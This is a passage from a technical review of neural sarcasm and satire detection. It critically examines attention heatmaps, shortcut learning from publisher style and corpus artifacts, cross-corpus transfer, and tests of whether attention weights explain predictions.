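The researchers called one pattern semantic coherence between the context and the reply. In a forum exchange, a writer says that he has held his tongue for as long as he can, and the sarcastic reply is that he doesn't hold his tongue very often when it serves an anti-gay argument. The sentence about holding his tongue had the highest weight, and the workers chose it too. On Twitter, one person writes "republicans retain majority control of house" and another replies "hooray for gerrymandering" (drawing electoral districts to favour one party). The words with the highest weights were "retain" and "gerrymandering". The researchers regard the match in the first exchange as a sign of contextual understanding, and the tweets as similar behaviour.

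In other exchanges, they found opposing sentiments. The top sentence of one forum post contained "disgusting" and "sickening", while the top sentence of the reply contained "I love you". In a pair of tweets, the prominent words were "mediocre" and "gutsy". They also put "bums" and "welfare", from an exchange about politicians, in this group, although the two words are not opposites.

The top-weighted sentences in replies often contained sarcasm markers, such as the emoticon ":p" or interjections like "ah" and "hmm". In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues added that words of exaggerated praise, such as "greatest" and "perfect", also received high weights.

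Each reading is reasonable by itself, but together they leave hardly any heatmap that would count against the model. People who argue online usually stay on the subject and usually disagree, so most sentences in the earlier post either share a topic with the reply or differ from it in sentiment. If the heaviest words are similar, the researchers can say the model found coherence, and if they are opposed, that it found incongruity. Weight on a sentence unrelated to the reply might have counted as a failure, but there are probably few such sentences. The researchers did not treat even disagreement with the workers as a failure. In the exchange with "I love you", most workers preferred a different sentence, about the other man's mother, because the reply also mentions mothers. These workers relied on the shared topic, while the researchers credited the model with finding the clash.

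The sarcasm in the gerrymandering tweet depends on the clash between "hooray" and "gerrymandering", or between "hooray" and the news. "Retain" and "gerrymandering" mainly indicate that the exchange is about elections. A classifier that had only learned that people on Twitter are often sarcastic about elections could highlight the same words. This is a real possibility because the sincere tweets came from searches for hashtags such as #happy, #love and #sad, and tweets about congressional districts may be rare among them. It remains a guess, since the researchers give no word counts. In the 2018 paper, the top word in what appears to be the same news tweet is "majority" instead of "retain". The researchers don't comment on the change, and their interpretation is the same.

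A more basic problem with the claim of coherence is that the model computes the weights in the earlier post without using the reply. The sentence about holding one's tongue would have had the same weight whatever the reply said. The two messages may well share a phrase, but the heatmap can't show that the model detected this. The researchers point out that the model learns both sets of weights simultaneously. During training, errors on whole exchanges adjust both attention layers, which can teach the model which kinds of sentence tend to attract sarcasm. But joint training doesn't let the trained model compare a particular post with a particular reply.

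### What the F-scores add

If the model classifies replies better with context, that might still suggest it uses the context the way the heatmaps seem to show. The table gives the average F-score for the two labels, in percent.

| Model | Input | Forum | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Reply | 67.5 | 66.5 | 72.4 |
| Two separate LSTMs | Both messages | 69.1 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Conditional LSTM | Both messages | 71.9 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
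| Sentence attention | Reply | 69.8 | 73.2 | 74.7 |
| Sentence attention | Both messages | 70.3 | 75.0 | 75.4 |
| Word and sentence attention | Both messages | 67.8 | 72.9 | 74.6 |

The conditional LSTM has no attention. One LSTM processes the earlier message, and its final memory becomes the starting memory of the LSTM that processes the reply. In principle, it can treat "wonderful" differently after a cancelled flight. It scored 4.4 points higher than the reply-only LSTM on the forum posts, 8.0 higher on Twitter and 0.6 higher on Reddit. Adding context to the sentence-attention model raised its scores by 0.5, 1.7 and 0.7 points. Context helped more without attention on the forum posts and Twitter, and about as much on Reddit, so the improvement can't validate the attention weights. It also doesn't show that either model detects clashes between the two messages. On Twitter, the attention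 model scored slightly higher than the conditional LSTM even though it can only add up evidence from the two messages.

Most of the attention model's advantage on Twitter was present without any context. With the reply alone, it scored 73.2, while the plain LSTM scored 66.5. Sentence attention can hardly be the reason, because the researchers treated each tweet as a single sentence, and a softmax over one score always gives a weight of 1. The input did differ, since the attention model averaged the word embeddings and so ignored word order. About 70% of the replies also had only one earlier tweet, so in most exchanges each message gave sentence attention only one sentence to weight.

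The heatmaps of individual words in tweets come from models with word-level attention. The model in the table scored 72.9 on Twitter, and another with word-level attention alone scored 72.6. Both had access to the earlier tweets, but both scored lower than the sentence-attention model that had only the reply. Even with weight on "retain" or "majority", the word-attention models classified replies no better than a model that ignored the news tweet.

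An explicit measure of incongruity did not help much either. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, an older type of linear classifier, on hand-built features. When they added features from the earlier message, including whether its sentiment differed from that of the reply, the average score on the forum posts fell from 65.8 to 63.1. The added features also included the words of the earlier post, which may have obscured a useful cue.

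In 2018 Ghosh and colleagues also trained the sentence-attention models on Reddit and tested them on the forum posts. Adding context lowered the average score on the forum posts from 65.1 to 63.2. If the models had learned a general way to relate replies to earlier posts, context should have helped somewhat on another discussion site. But the two collections may not represent the same kind of sarcasm, because writers labelled the Reddit posts and readers labelled the forum posts. The researchers mention this difference in labelling and also suspect that the topics differed.

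The model also did poorly on long replies, even though sentence attention should help it pick out the important sentence. About 75% of the sarcastic forum posts it missed had five or more sentences, while the average reply in the collection had 3.5. The researchers think the rest of the post obscures the sarcastic cue.

The 2017 paper ends its discussion of the heatmaps with the warning about attention weights mentioned earlier. It also proposes studying subtler replies, without sarcasm markers or openly opposed sentiment. These would be a better test because a classifier can use a marker such as ":p" to predict the label without using the context. The longer 2018 paper omits the warning and concludes that attention-based models can identify inherent characteristics of sarcasm, including incongruity.

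### Attention between a comment and its reply

Later models let the comment and the reply influence each other's weights. In *Attentional Multi-Reading Sarcasm Detection*, Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) built a model that scores each word of the comment against each word of the reply. The score is the dot product of the two words' bidirectional LSTM vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. A second branch processes the reply alone, and the output combines both branches.

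Ghaeini and colleagues illustrate the attention weights with one exchange from Reddit. The comment reports that a man in a cinema accidentally shot himself when his concealed weapon went off. Someone replies sarcastically, "just another responsible gun owner exercising his rights under the 2nd amendment". Attention linked "gun" to "shoots", "concealed" and "weapon", and "his" to "himself". Ghaeini and colleagues describe these pairs as relevant but admit that they still can't clearly explain the prediction. This attention is based on dot products, which tend to be high for similar vectors, and words on the same subject often have similar vectors. It could therefore easily link "gun" to "weapon" even if the reply were sincere, for example that every gun owner should take a safety course.

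They therefore turned to attention saliency, the absolute value of the derivative of the prediction with respect to each attention weight. It estimates how strongly the prediction would respond to a small change in that weight. The highest values linked "another responsible gun" to "man accidentally shoots". This comes closer to the sarcasm, which depends on calling a man responsible after he has shot himself by accident. Saliency is also better evidence, because it estimates the effect of a weight and not just its size. However, the absolute value doesn't show whether a pair pushed the prediction towards "sarcastic" or away from it. Ghaeini and colleagues say that the result verifies the model's understanding because it agrees with human intuition, but this is again evidence of plausibility. They show no sincere reply for comparison.

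Their other experiments suggest that these links add little to the classifier's performance. Removing attention lowered the F-score from 69.5 to 69.1 and accuracy from 69.45% to 69.22%, a difference of about 150 answers out of 64,666. A version that used only the reply reached 69.04% accuracy. These results show that a classifier can do almost as well on this collection without attention, or without the comment. They don't prove that the full model makes no use of its attention weights, since a different version may learn to compensate for the missing part.

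*Bi-ISCA* (Mishra, Kaushik and Dey, 2020) links the messages differently. It summarizes each message in two vectors, one for each reading direction, and takes the dot product of each summary with every word vector of the other message. The network then multiplies the word vectors by these scores. The scores don't pass through a softmax, so they can be negative or greater than 1 and don't add up to 1. The paper draws them as a heatmap, but they are not attention weights in the usual sense.

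The paper shows four exchanges, all sarcastic and all correctly classified. In the first, a comment describes a traumatized dog being caressed for the first time, and the reply calls it an "amazing" idea to force a terrified dog to be petted. "Traumatized", "amazing" and "force" all had high scores, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the incongruity between the two messages. In another exchange, they say it learned to link "microsoft" in the comment with the abbreviation "m" in the reply. But each score relates one word to a summary of the whole other message, so high scores for "microsoft" and "m" could reflect such a link or could equally mean that each word fits the general subject of the exchange.

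Their F-scores of 75.7 on a balanced set of short Reddit exchanges and 91.7 on tweets don't settle the matter. When a tweet had several earlier tweets as context, the researchers paired it with each one separately. They don't state whether they kept all of a tweet's pairs on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they didn't, the model could have recognised some replies from training. The preprint also calls for some caution because its conclusion describes an unrelated project on representations of spoken words.

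In *Laughing at you or with you*, Ghosh, Shrivastava and Muresan (2021) trained BERT to determine whether a reply agrees with the previous post, disagrees with it or does neither. They also trained some versions to detect sarcasm, and the best of these raised the overall F-score from 62.2 to 65.3. To see why, they compared attention heads in versions with and without sarcasm training. In an exchange about creationism, the version with sarcasm training had stronger attention between "genesis" and the words "science" and "evolution". In another exchange, "religious" attended to "anti" and "ignorance" in that version, but only to "religious" in the version without sarcasm training.

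Comparing two models on the same text is a useful control that the other papers lack, but it doesn't separate topic from incongruity, because the opposed words, "Genesis" and "evolution", are also the debate's most obvious topic words. The heatmaps cover four exchanges, one from an LSTM and three from layer 6 of BERT. Ghosh and colleagues chose a single middle layer to avoid bias in selecting examples, but the exchanges were not a neutral selection. In all four, the reply was sarcastic, and the models with sarcasm training had labelled both the sarcasm and the disagreement correctly, while the single-task model had missed the disagreement. The heatmaps therefore can't show whether the same attention occurs when the model is wrong or the reply is sincere.

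The higher F-score may also have a simpler explanation. In this collection, 57% of the replies that disagree are sarcastic, compared with only 33% of those that agree. Features that help detect sarcasm would therefore help predict disagreement, whether they involve incongruity or just exclamation marks. In the LSTM's heatmap, the tokens that gained weight after sarcasm training included "oops" and "!!".

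### The missing measurement

None of these papers on replies presents a heatmap of a sincere reply, whereas Tay and colleagues showed a sincere sentence next to their sarcastic one. Nor does any of them measure, across a collection, how much attention goes to topic words and how much to incongruous ones. The closest is the comparison with the crowd workers, which concerned whole sentences and included only sarcastic replies.

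To measure whether attention falls on topic words or on the words that clash, annotators could mark the clashing words in a few hundred sarcastic exchanges, and researchers could use word counts from the training data to identify topic words associated with a label. They could then compare the average attention weight of each group, adjusted for the number of words in it. Repeating the calculation for sincere replies on the same topics would show whether the pattern is related to sarcasm. If "gun" and "weapon" get equally high weights in both kinds of exchange, their weights don't explain why the model labeled one exchange sarcastic. The results wouldn't establish whether the prediction depends on these words, but they would test where attention goes across many exchanges instead of illustrating it with a few selected pictures.

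### Explanations by example

Wen and Rezapour (2026), in *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection*, object to using attention weights to explain sarcasm detection. They also object to LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods that score each word by its effect on the prediction. They argue that all these methods can only indicate which parts of the text matter. When a writer uses an analogy to be sarcastic, without strong sentiment words, every word may get a similar score, and a reader can't interpret the result. They base this argument on the nature of sarcasm and cite earlier work on how unstable such methods can be, but they don't measure how often the problem occurs.

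Their alternative is to explain a prediction by pointing to similar comments. The model turns a text into a vector and compares it with a set of prototypes, about 20 for each label, which start out as the centres of clusters of training texts. The similarity to a prototype at distance d is

exp(−(d² + ε) / σ²)

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance and ε is a small constant. To make a prototype readable, Wen and Rezapour replace it with the nearest real comment from the training data. An explanation then consists of the comments that the new text most resembles.

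A separate part of the model handles incongruity by dividing the text into its sentiment words and everything else, then comparing each part with positive and negative prototypes. In "Oh no, a rainy day again! This is great!", the word "great" is openly positive, while the rest suggests a negative opinion. During training, the rest of the text always gets the opposite sentiment label to its sentiment words if the text is sarcastic and the same label if it is sincere, without an annotator judging whether the two parts clash.

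The output layer then multiplies each similarity by a learned number and adds up the results. Wen and Rezapour chose this design because it keeps each prototype's contribution visible, and they acknowledge that the output layer doesn't model interactions between the two kinds of sentiment. The four inequalities therefore apply here too, and the sentiment similarities alone can't reproduce the table of clashes. The language model that encodes the whole text can represent a clash, but the user sees the result only as a resemblance to other comments. If the closest comment is a sarcastic remark about the same politician, the user can't tell whether the two texts are close because of their irony or because of the name.

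## Satirical headlines and sarcasm classifiers on new data

Sarcasm in online replies is hard to study because a reply may clash with something in another person's message. Misra and Arora (2019), in *Sarcasm Detection using Hybrid Neural Network*, avoided this problem by collecting news headlines, which make sense on their own. They labelled 11,725 headlines from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, as sarcastic and 14,984 from the news site HuffPost as not sarcastic. They expected much less noise than in tweets labelled by hashtag, because professional writers make few spelling mistakes and The Onion publishes only satire.

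### One newspaper for each label

The drawback is that all the sarcastic headlines among the 26,709 come from The Onion and all the others come from one other site, so a classifier's accuracy at detecting sarcasm is also its accuracy at identifying headlines from The Onion. Misra and Arora split the headlines into training and test sets at random, so only headlines from other publishers could show that a classifier relies on house style. *News Headlines Dataset For Sarcasm Detection* (2022) describes a larger version with 28,619 headlines, but they come from the same two sites.

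Misra and Arora's baseline was a convolutional network, which detects short sequences of words wherever they occur in a headline. Its accuracy was 84.88%, compared with 56% for labelling every headline non-sarcastic. They then added a bidirectional LSTM with attention pooling, and accuracy rose to 89.7%, or about 130 more correct answers on a test set of about 2,670 headlines. Because they added the LSTM and the attention layer at the same time, the improvement could come from either. An ablation study, which removes one part at a time, could have separated their effects, but the paper was a university assignment, and Misra and Arora left the study for later because they were short of time.

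Misra and Arora had predicted that attention would emphasize incongruous phrases, and they checked this with four heatmaps. In "majority of nations civic engagement centered around oppressing other people", the weight fell on "civic engagement" and "oppressing other people". In another headline it fell on "excited for" and a rude phrase about K-pop at an opening ceremony. The other two heatmaps highlighted "bald man" and "stopped paying attention", neither of which is incongruous. Misra and Arora explain that a headline about a bald man is probably ridiculing someone, and that "stopped paying attention" is more likely in satire than in sincere news. Both explanations imply that the phrases correlate with the label. If The Onion writes about unnamed men more often than HuffPost does, "bald man" also helps identify which of the two published the headline.

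All four headlines were sarcastic, and the model had classified them correctly with high confidence. Heatmaps of HuffPost headlines or of mistakes might have looked much the same. The heatmaps also leave out the convolutional network, which feeds into the output separately and had reached almost 85% without attention. Even where a heatmap highlights words that really clash, the model may have recognized the headline by some other sequence of words.

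Misra and Arora criticized earlier sarcasm detectors because a model without common knowledge might "just pick up some discriminative lexical cues". This criticism also applies to their own model, which had no source of such knowledge beyond its word embeddings and the headlines. They planned to add one in future work.

### Keeping satirical sites apart

Yang, Mukherjee and Dragut (2017), in *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features*, had already guarded against this problem. They collected more than 16,000 satirical articles from 14 websites and put each site in only one data split because, they wrote, the task might otherwise become recognizing news sites. For example, the training set contained The Onion and The Spoof, and the test set contained SatireWorld, The Beaverton and Ossurworld. Their network, which applies attention to paragraphs,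 had an F-score of 91.5 on satire from the unseen sites. A linear classifier using only single words and word pairs scored 86.4, so satirical sites evidently share many verbal habits.

The precaution covered only the satirical sites, so a classifier could still learn to recognize the mainstream outlets and label everything else satire. Some of the terms that a linear classifier associated with true news are consistent with this, including "com", "video" and "pictured". Yang and colleagues interpret these terms as signs that real reporters back up their stories, but the terms could also be left over from web addresses and photo captions.

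Yang and colleagues illustrate the paragraph attention with one satirical article, about a Canadian broadcaster's plan to remake *Anne of Green Gables*. They rescaled the weights so that the highest was 1 and the lowest 0. They felt that a paragraph scoring 0.98 was humorous and one scoring 0.86 was sarcastic, but admitted that this was subjective. Across the whole article, the scores follow a simpler pattern, with the four paragraphs that contain quotations between 0.68 and 1.00 and the other four between 0.00 and 0.39. One paragraph without a quotation scored only 0.04, even though it includes the joke that the series should appeal to "the corseted and bonnet clad Canadian millennial". The attention layer also receives counts of punctuation marks and capital letters as input, and Yang and colleagues note that the highly weighted paragraphs have more quotation marks and capitals. A single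 article can't establish what the layer responds to, but this one gives little reason to think that it responds to irony.

### Training a detector to ignore the publisher

McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, tried to keep a satire classifier from learning features of the publisher. They collected 320,219 articles from four German-language news publications and 9,643 from eleven satirical ones, and recorded the source of each. In their model, a feature extractor made of a bidirectional LSTM and an attention layer turns an article into a vector. From this vector, a satire detector predicts whether the article is satirical, and a publication identifier predicts which of the 15 publications it comes from.

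Let Jₛ be the error of the satire detector and Jₚ the error of the publication identifier. Training adjusts each of these two parts to reduce its own error. The extractor's parameters θ change by a different rule:

θ := θ − η (∂Jₛ/∂θ − λ ∂Jₚ/∂θ)

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. The minus sign before λ makes the extractor increase the identifier's error while it reduces the detector's. The method is called adversarial because the identifier keeps adapting to the vectors it receives, so the extractor has to keep changing those vectors to increase its error.

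The table gives the results on the test articles, in percent. The F-score for publications is an average weighted by the number of articles from each publication.

| Model | Satire F-score | Publication F-score | Publication accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 0.0 | 37.8 | 53.9 |
| No adversary | 66.5 | 49.3 | 55.7 |
| Adversary, λ = 0.2 | 66.0 | 39.5 | 54.8 |
| Adversary, λ = 0.7 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

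With λ at 0.2, the identifier did little better than always naming the most common newspaper, while satire detection barely declined. McHardy and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to detect satire even when training penalizes it for identifying publications. But about 97% of the articles are regular news, so the publication scores mostly measure whether the identifier can tell four news publications apart, which a satire detector never needs to do. The shortcut only requires telling the satirical sites from the news publications, which in this corpus is the same as predicting the label. No penalty could remove that information completely without also removing the ability to detect satire. McHardy and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks share cues and can't be fully separated.

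At λ = 0.7, the identifier assigned 98.7% of the articles to Eine Zeitung, a satirical site with only 416 articles in the corpus. If the vectors had lost all information about the publisher, the best strategy would have been to always predict the most common newspaper, which is right 53.9% of the time. The score of zero therefore shows that the extractor produced vectors that this particular identifier misclassified. A new identifier trained on the finished vectors might still recover the publisher. McHardy and colleagues trained a new identifier for the model without an adversary, but they don't report doing so for the adversarial models.

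McHardy and colleagues also compared attention weights with and without the adversary on two satirical passages. One, from Der Postillon, begins "Erfurt (dpo)", a parody of the way German newspapers credit the news agency dpa. Without the adversary, attention focused on "dpo". With the adversary at λ = 0.2, attention shifted from "dpo" to "die Mordserie" ("the series of murders"). The other passage is about a proposal to let refugees' families join them only if the mothers-in-law come too. The model without the adversary spread its attention evenly, while the adversarial model highlighted words that the researchers consider humorous.

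These examples are consistent with the model relying less on the publisher, at least where "dpo" is concerned. But "series of murders" is not an obvious sign of satire, since it could appear in any crime report. "dpo" is also informative to a human reader. In their talk slides, McHardy and colleagues present this passage to the audience as a puzzle and point out that no agency called dpo exists. A reader who notices the fake agency has found evidence of parody, whereas a classifier may have learned only that "dpo" appears in texts labelled satire, and the heatmap would look the same either way.

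McHardy and colleagues worried that classifiers would perform poorly on unseen publishers, but they split the articles at random, so their test set contained the same 15 publications as the training set. Stöckl (2018), in *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, had tested unseen publishers with a simpler classifier, a linear model of single words and word pairs. He first deleted publisher names, author names and footers from about 64,000 German-language articles. On a random test set, the classifier had an F-score of 96.9 for satire. Even with the deletions, the same type of model identified the publisher with 98.4% accuracy.

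Stöckl then withheld all articles from one regular newspaper and one satirical site during training and tested the classifier on those two. The F-score fell to 76.3. On the random test set, the classifier had mislabelled 11 of 11,892 regular articles as satirical, or about one in 1,100. The precision and recall he reports for the unseen newspaper imply a rate of about one in 14. The classifier had still learned something that transferred to new sources, since labelling every article satirical would score only 40. But the random test had made it look far more reliable than it was, and discovering this did not require attention weights.

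### From one sarcasm corpus to another

Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, ran the same kind of test on sarcasm. They used four corpora:

- Sarcasm Corpus V2 contains posts from online debates about subjects such as abortion and gun control, labelled by readers.
- MUStARD contains dialogue from television series such as *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, labelled by annotators.
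- iSarcasmEval contains tweets labelled by the people who wrote them.
- The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus (CSC) is new. Participants read descriptions of everyday situations and typed what they would say to a friend or colleague. They then rated how sarcastic their answers were, and other people rated them as well.

They balanced the corpora so that half of the texts in each were sarcastic. Then they trained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related transformer, on one corpus at a time and tested each model on held-out texts from the same corpus and on the other three. The table shows BERT's F-scores. The CSC texts were labelled by other people and given to the model without the preceding context. Random guessing would score about 0.50.

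| Trained on | Same corpus | CSC | MUStARD | Sarcasm Corpus V2 | iSarcasmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | 0.70 | – | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| MUStARD | 0.63 | 0.52 | – | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.46 | – | 0.45 |
| iSarcasmEval | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | – |

The model trained on debate posts was the best on its own corpus but did worse than guessing on the other three. RoBERTa trained on the same posts scored 0.80 on them and between 0.49 and 0.54 elsewhere. Some of the other failures are less informative. RoBERTa scored 0.44 on MUStARD after training on it, so it had learned little that could transfer. MUStARD has 690 texts, and the training settings allowed only about 14 updates of the model's parameters.

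Adding the situation or the preceding dialogue raised scores by at most 0.03 on held-out texts from the same corpus and had no consistent effect on transfer. In CSC, many participants responded to the same 72 situations, and about half of the first 32 described annoying or silly behaviour to encourage sarcasm. If answers to the same situation were in both the training and test sets, the small improvement on CSC could come from the model learning which situations attract sarcasm rather than from comparing the answer with the situation.

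### Different kinds of sarcasm

Jang and Frassinelli attribute the poor transfer to real differences between the corpora rather than concluding that their models had learned shortcuts. People in online debates use sarcasm to attack strangers, the conversations in CSC and MUStARD contain more friendly mockery, and many of the tweets are self-deprecating. A model could learn to recognize aggressive sarcasm without relying on shortcuts and still miss self-deprecating sarcasm.

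Poor transfer alone doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut. By Geirhos and colleagues' definition, a shortcut fails on data where the intended solution would still work. If two corpora contain different kinds of sarcasm, or if writers labelled one and readers the other, even a model that had learned the intended solution for one corpus might fail on the other. This objection applies less to Stöckl's test because its satirical and regular articles came from the same genres as the earlier data, although publishers may have different styles of satire.

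To support their explanation, Jang and Frassinelli counted word categories in two groups of sarcastic texts from each corpus. Only the model trained on that corpus had recognized the first group, and only models trained on other corpora had recognized the second. In the debate posts, the first group contained more anger, swearing and internet slang. In MUStARD, it contained more words about family and achievement, probably because the characters in *The Big Bang Theory* often talk about success. In CSC, it contained more words of agreement and religious words, mostly from exclamations such as "oh my god".

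Anger may belong to a particular style of sarcasm, but family and achievement are topics. A model that detects sarcasm only when a character mentions them has learned the subject matter of a television series. However, the comparison includes only sarcastic texts, so it doesn't show whether these words are more common in sarcastic texts than in sincere ones from the same corpus. The results could reflect differences between the corpora in their styles of sarcasm, in the shortcuts they offer, or in both.

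Text length is one possible shortcut, although it doesn't make a text sarcastic. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a transformer on an Urdu news corpus in which fake articles were 3.4 times as long as real ones, then tested it on a corpus where the lengths were similar. The model labeled 99.7% of the new articles fake, although only half of them were. In Sarcasm Corpus V2, Haroon counted an average of 41.6 words in sarcastic posts and 55.8 in the others. Texts in the other three corpora that Jang and Frassinelli used average 11 to 18 words without context. A model that had learned to associate short posts with sarcasm might label nearly all of these texts sarcastic, which could explain scores below 0.50. This is a guess, because Jang and Frassinelli don't report how often their models predicted each label, but those counts would be a simple way to check it.

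According to *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion* (2025), most models detect sarcasm in sitcom dialogue better when they are given the speaker's identity, but models trained with that information do much worse on other data. Information about which characters are usually sarcastic helps only within that series. Models that process sound can rely on canned laughter in the same way.

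### A test set with spurious cues

A test set made by editing texts from the same corpus avoids some of the uncertainty about different kinds of sarcasm. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-View Incongruity Learning for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection*, built one for tweets with images. They started with 1,000 random examples from MMSD, a standard collection labelled by hashtag. For some, they reversed the sentiment of the text or replaced the things it mentioned with things in the image. For others, they swapped the images or wrote a text that merely described the picture. The resulting set, SPMSD, contains 573 sarcastic and 427 non-sarcastic examples. (A later section covers edits to the text as a method in its own right.)

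MICL is the classifier Guo and colleagues propose, and DMSD-CL is an earlier one also meant to resist spurious correlations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Input | MMSD | SPMSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Text | 85.51 | 51.30 |
| DMSD-CL | Text and image | 88.95 | 60.60 |
| MICL without augmented training data | Text and image | 91.91 | 56.90 |
| MICL | Text and image | 92.08 | 68.70 |
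| ChatGPT 4 | Text and image | 76.11 | 70.20 |

RoBERTa scored below the 57.3% that labelling every SPMSD example sarcastic would achieve. But RoBERTa receives only the text, so it could not detect a changed label when only the image had changed. The drop for models that receive both text and image is stronger evidence. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the writer of a tweet loves getting to work before everyone else and calls waking up at 3:30 "so rewarding". The researchers changed the tweet so that the writer hates this and finds it "so frustrating", but MILNet, an older model, still labelled it sarcastic.

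The two versions of MICL differ by only 0.17 points on the ordinary test set but by almost 12 on the edited one, so the ordinary test could not have shown which was more robust. However, the augmented training data included texts in which ChatGPT had replaced key entities or reversed sentiment words, and Guo and colleagues made similar changes to build SPMSD. Part of the augmented version's advantage may therefore come from training on this kind of edit. Testing on other kinds of edits would show how much comes from better detection of incongruity.

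### Large language models

ChatGPT 4 had the smallest drop in the table, from 76% to 70%. Guo and colleagues had not trained it on MMSD, so it had less chance to learn that collection's correlations. But it was much less accurate on the original tweets, and its F-score for sarcasm on the edited set was 66.4, below MICL's 73.9.

More recent work suggests that large language models have reduced the problem without solving it. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes them as the state of the art in sarcasm detection, but sensitive to the wording of the prompt and weak on cultural nuances. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, cites a benchmark in which models performed worse on varieties of English from countries where it is mainly a second language than on varieties such as British English, with the largest drop on sarcasm. In *Sarc7* (2025), Gemini 2.5 reached an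 average F-score of only 0.37 when sorting sarcastic remarks into seven types, such as deadpan or brooding. But this score is weak evidence of a shortcut, because naming the type is harder than detecting sarcasm and the human annotators also disagreed about some of the types.

In *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) tested more directly whether models recognize sarcasm or only notice a mismatch between caption and image. They paired each of 1,000 images with three captions: the original sarcastic one, a literal description, and a mismatched description taken from a similar image. They then asked four open vision-language models whether each caption was sarcastic. In the main comparison, a model got an image right only if it judged the original caption sarcastic and the mismatched one not sarcastic. Three of the models got between 7.4% and 13.4% of the images right, compared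 with 25% for random guessing and 71.5% for two human annotators.

These three models recognized only 8% to 14% of the sarcastic captions because they answered "no" to almost everything. That is a poor decision rule, but it doesn't necessarily mean they relied on a cue. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, assigned higher sarcasm scores to sarcastic captions than to mismatched ones in about 90% of comparisons. The fourth model, LLaVA, recognized 62.5% of the sarcastic captions. Mukhametsharip and colleagues say that it treated any inconsistency between image and text as sarcasm, but the accuracy and F-score they report imply that it correctly rejected about 86% of the mismatched captions. It rejected only 43% of the literal ones, though their explanation predicts that it would do better on those.

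The benchmark also has a problem similar to that of the headlines corpus. People wrote the sarcastic captions on Twitter, while a language model wrote the literal descriptions. A BERT classifier that Mukhametsharip and colleagues trained on the captions without the images got both captions right for 99.3% of the images. Qwen's ability to rank the captions may therefore reflect differences in writing style.

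Mukhametsharip and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also altering individual examples. They added words such as "ironic", hashtags or text inside the image to examples that were not sarcastic, without changing the relation between image and caption. The models' answers changed substantially, especially when the change involved text in the image. Differences in authorship cannot explain this effect, because the rest of each example stayed the same. At least some recent models therefore still respond to surface cues instead of the relation that makes a caption sarcastic. However, the four models tested have only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the larger commercial models of 2026 may be less easily misled.

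## Changing the attention weights of a trained classifier

Testing a classifier on new publishers or edited captions can expose a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's heatmaps were right. If a heatmap is dark on "plane", a researcher can move that attention weight to other words, leave the rest of the trained classifier unchanged, and recompute the output to see whether the prediction depends on the weight. In 2019, such experiments started a dispute about whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

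### Attention and other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

They mainly tested bidirectional LSTMs with attention pooling. For comparison, they trained a model without an LSTM, in which each word's vector depends only on the word itself. Seven of their datasets require a choice between two labels. The others are questions about CNN news articles, questions about very short made-up stories (the bAbI tasks), and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled for inference.

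Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two attribution methods. One takes the derivative of the output with respect to each word while holding the attention weights fixed. The other, leave-one-out, deletes a word, reruns the whole model and records how much the output changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two methods rank the words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A τ of 0.4 means that, if there are no ties, the two methods put 70% of word pairs in the same order. Each cell in the table gives the average τ for the two labels.

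| Collection | Mean words per text | Gradients, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradients, no LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST), by sentiment | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), by sentiment | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Tweets, drug side effect or not | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
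| News, world or business | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Hospital records, acute or chronic anemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

With an LSTM, the weights were only loosely related to the other measures. The relation almost disappeared for hockey and baseball, where topic words are the right evidence. The figures in the last column are high partly because, when a word's vector doesn't depend on its context, the derivative with respect to the word contains its attention weight as a factor.

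A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their nearly arbitrary ranking could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the same noise should also affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. This only partly answers the objection, because gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure the effect of changing a word in the input, whereas an attention weight applies to a vector that the LSTM has already mixed with information from other words.

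### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace left the trained model's word vectors and output layer unchanged. They shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions hardly changed, even in texts where a single word had held most of the weight before the shuffling.

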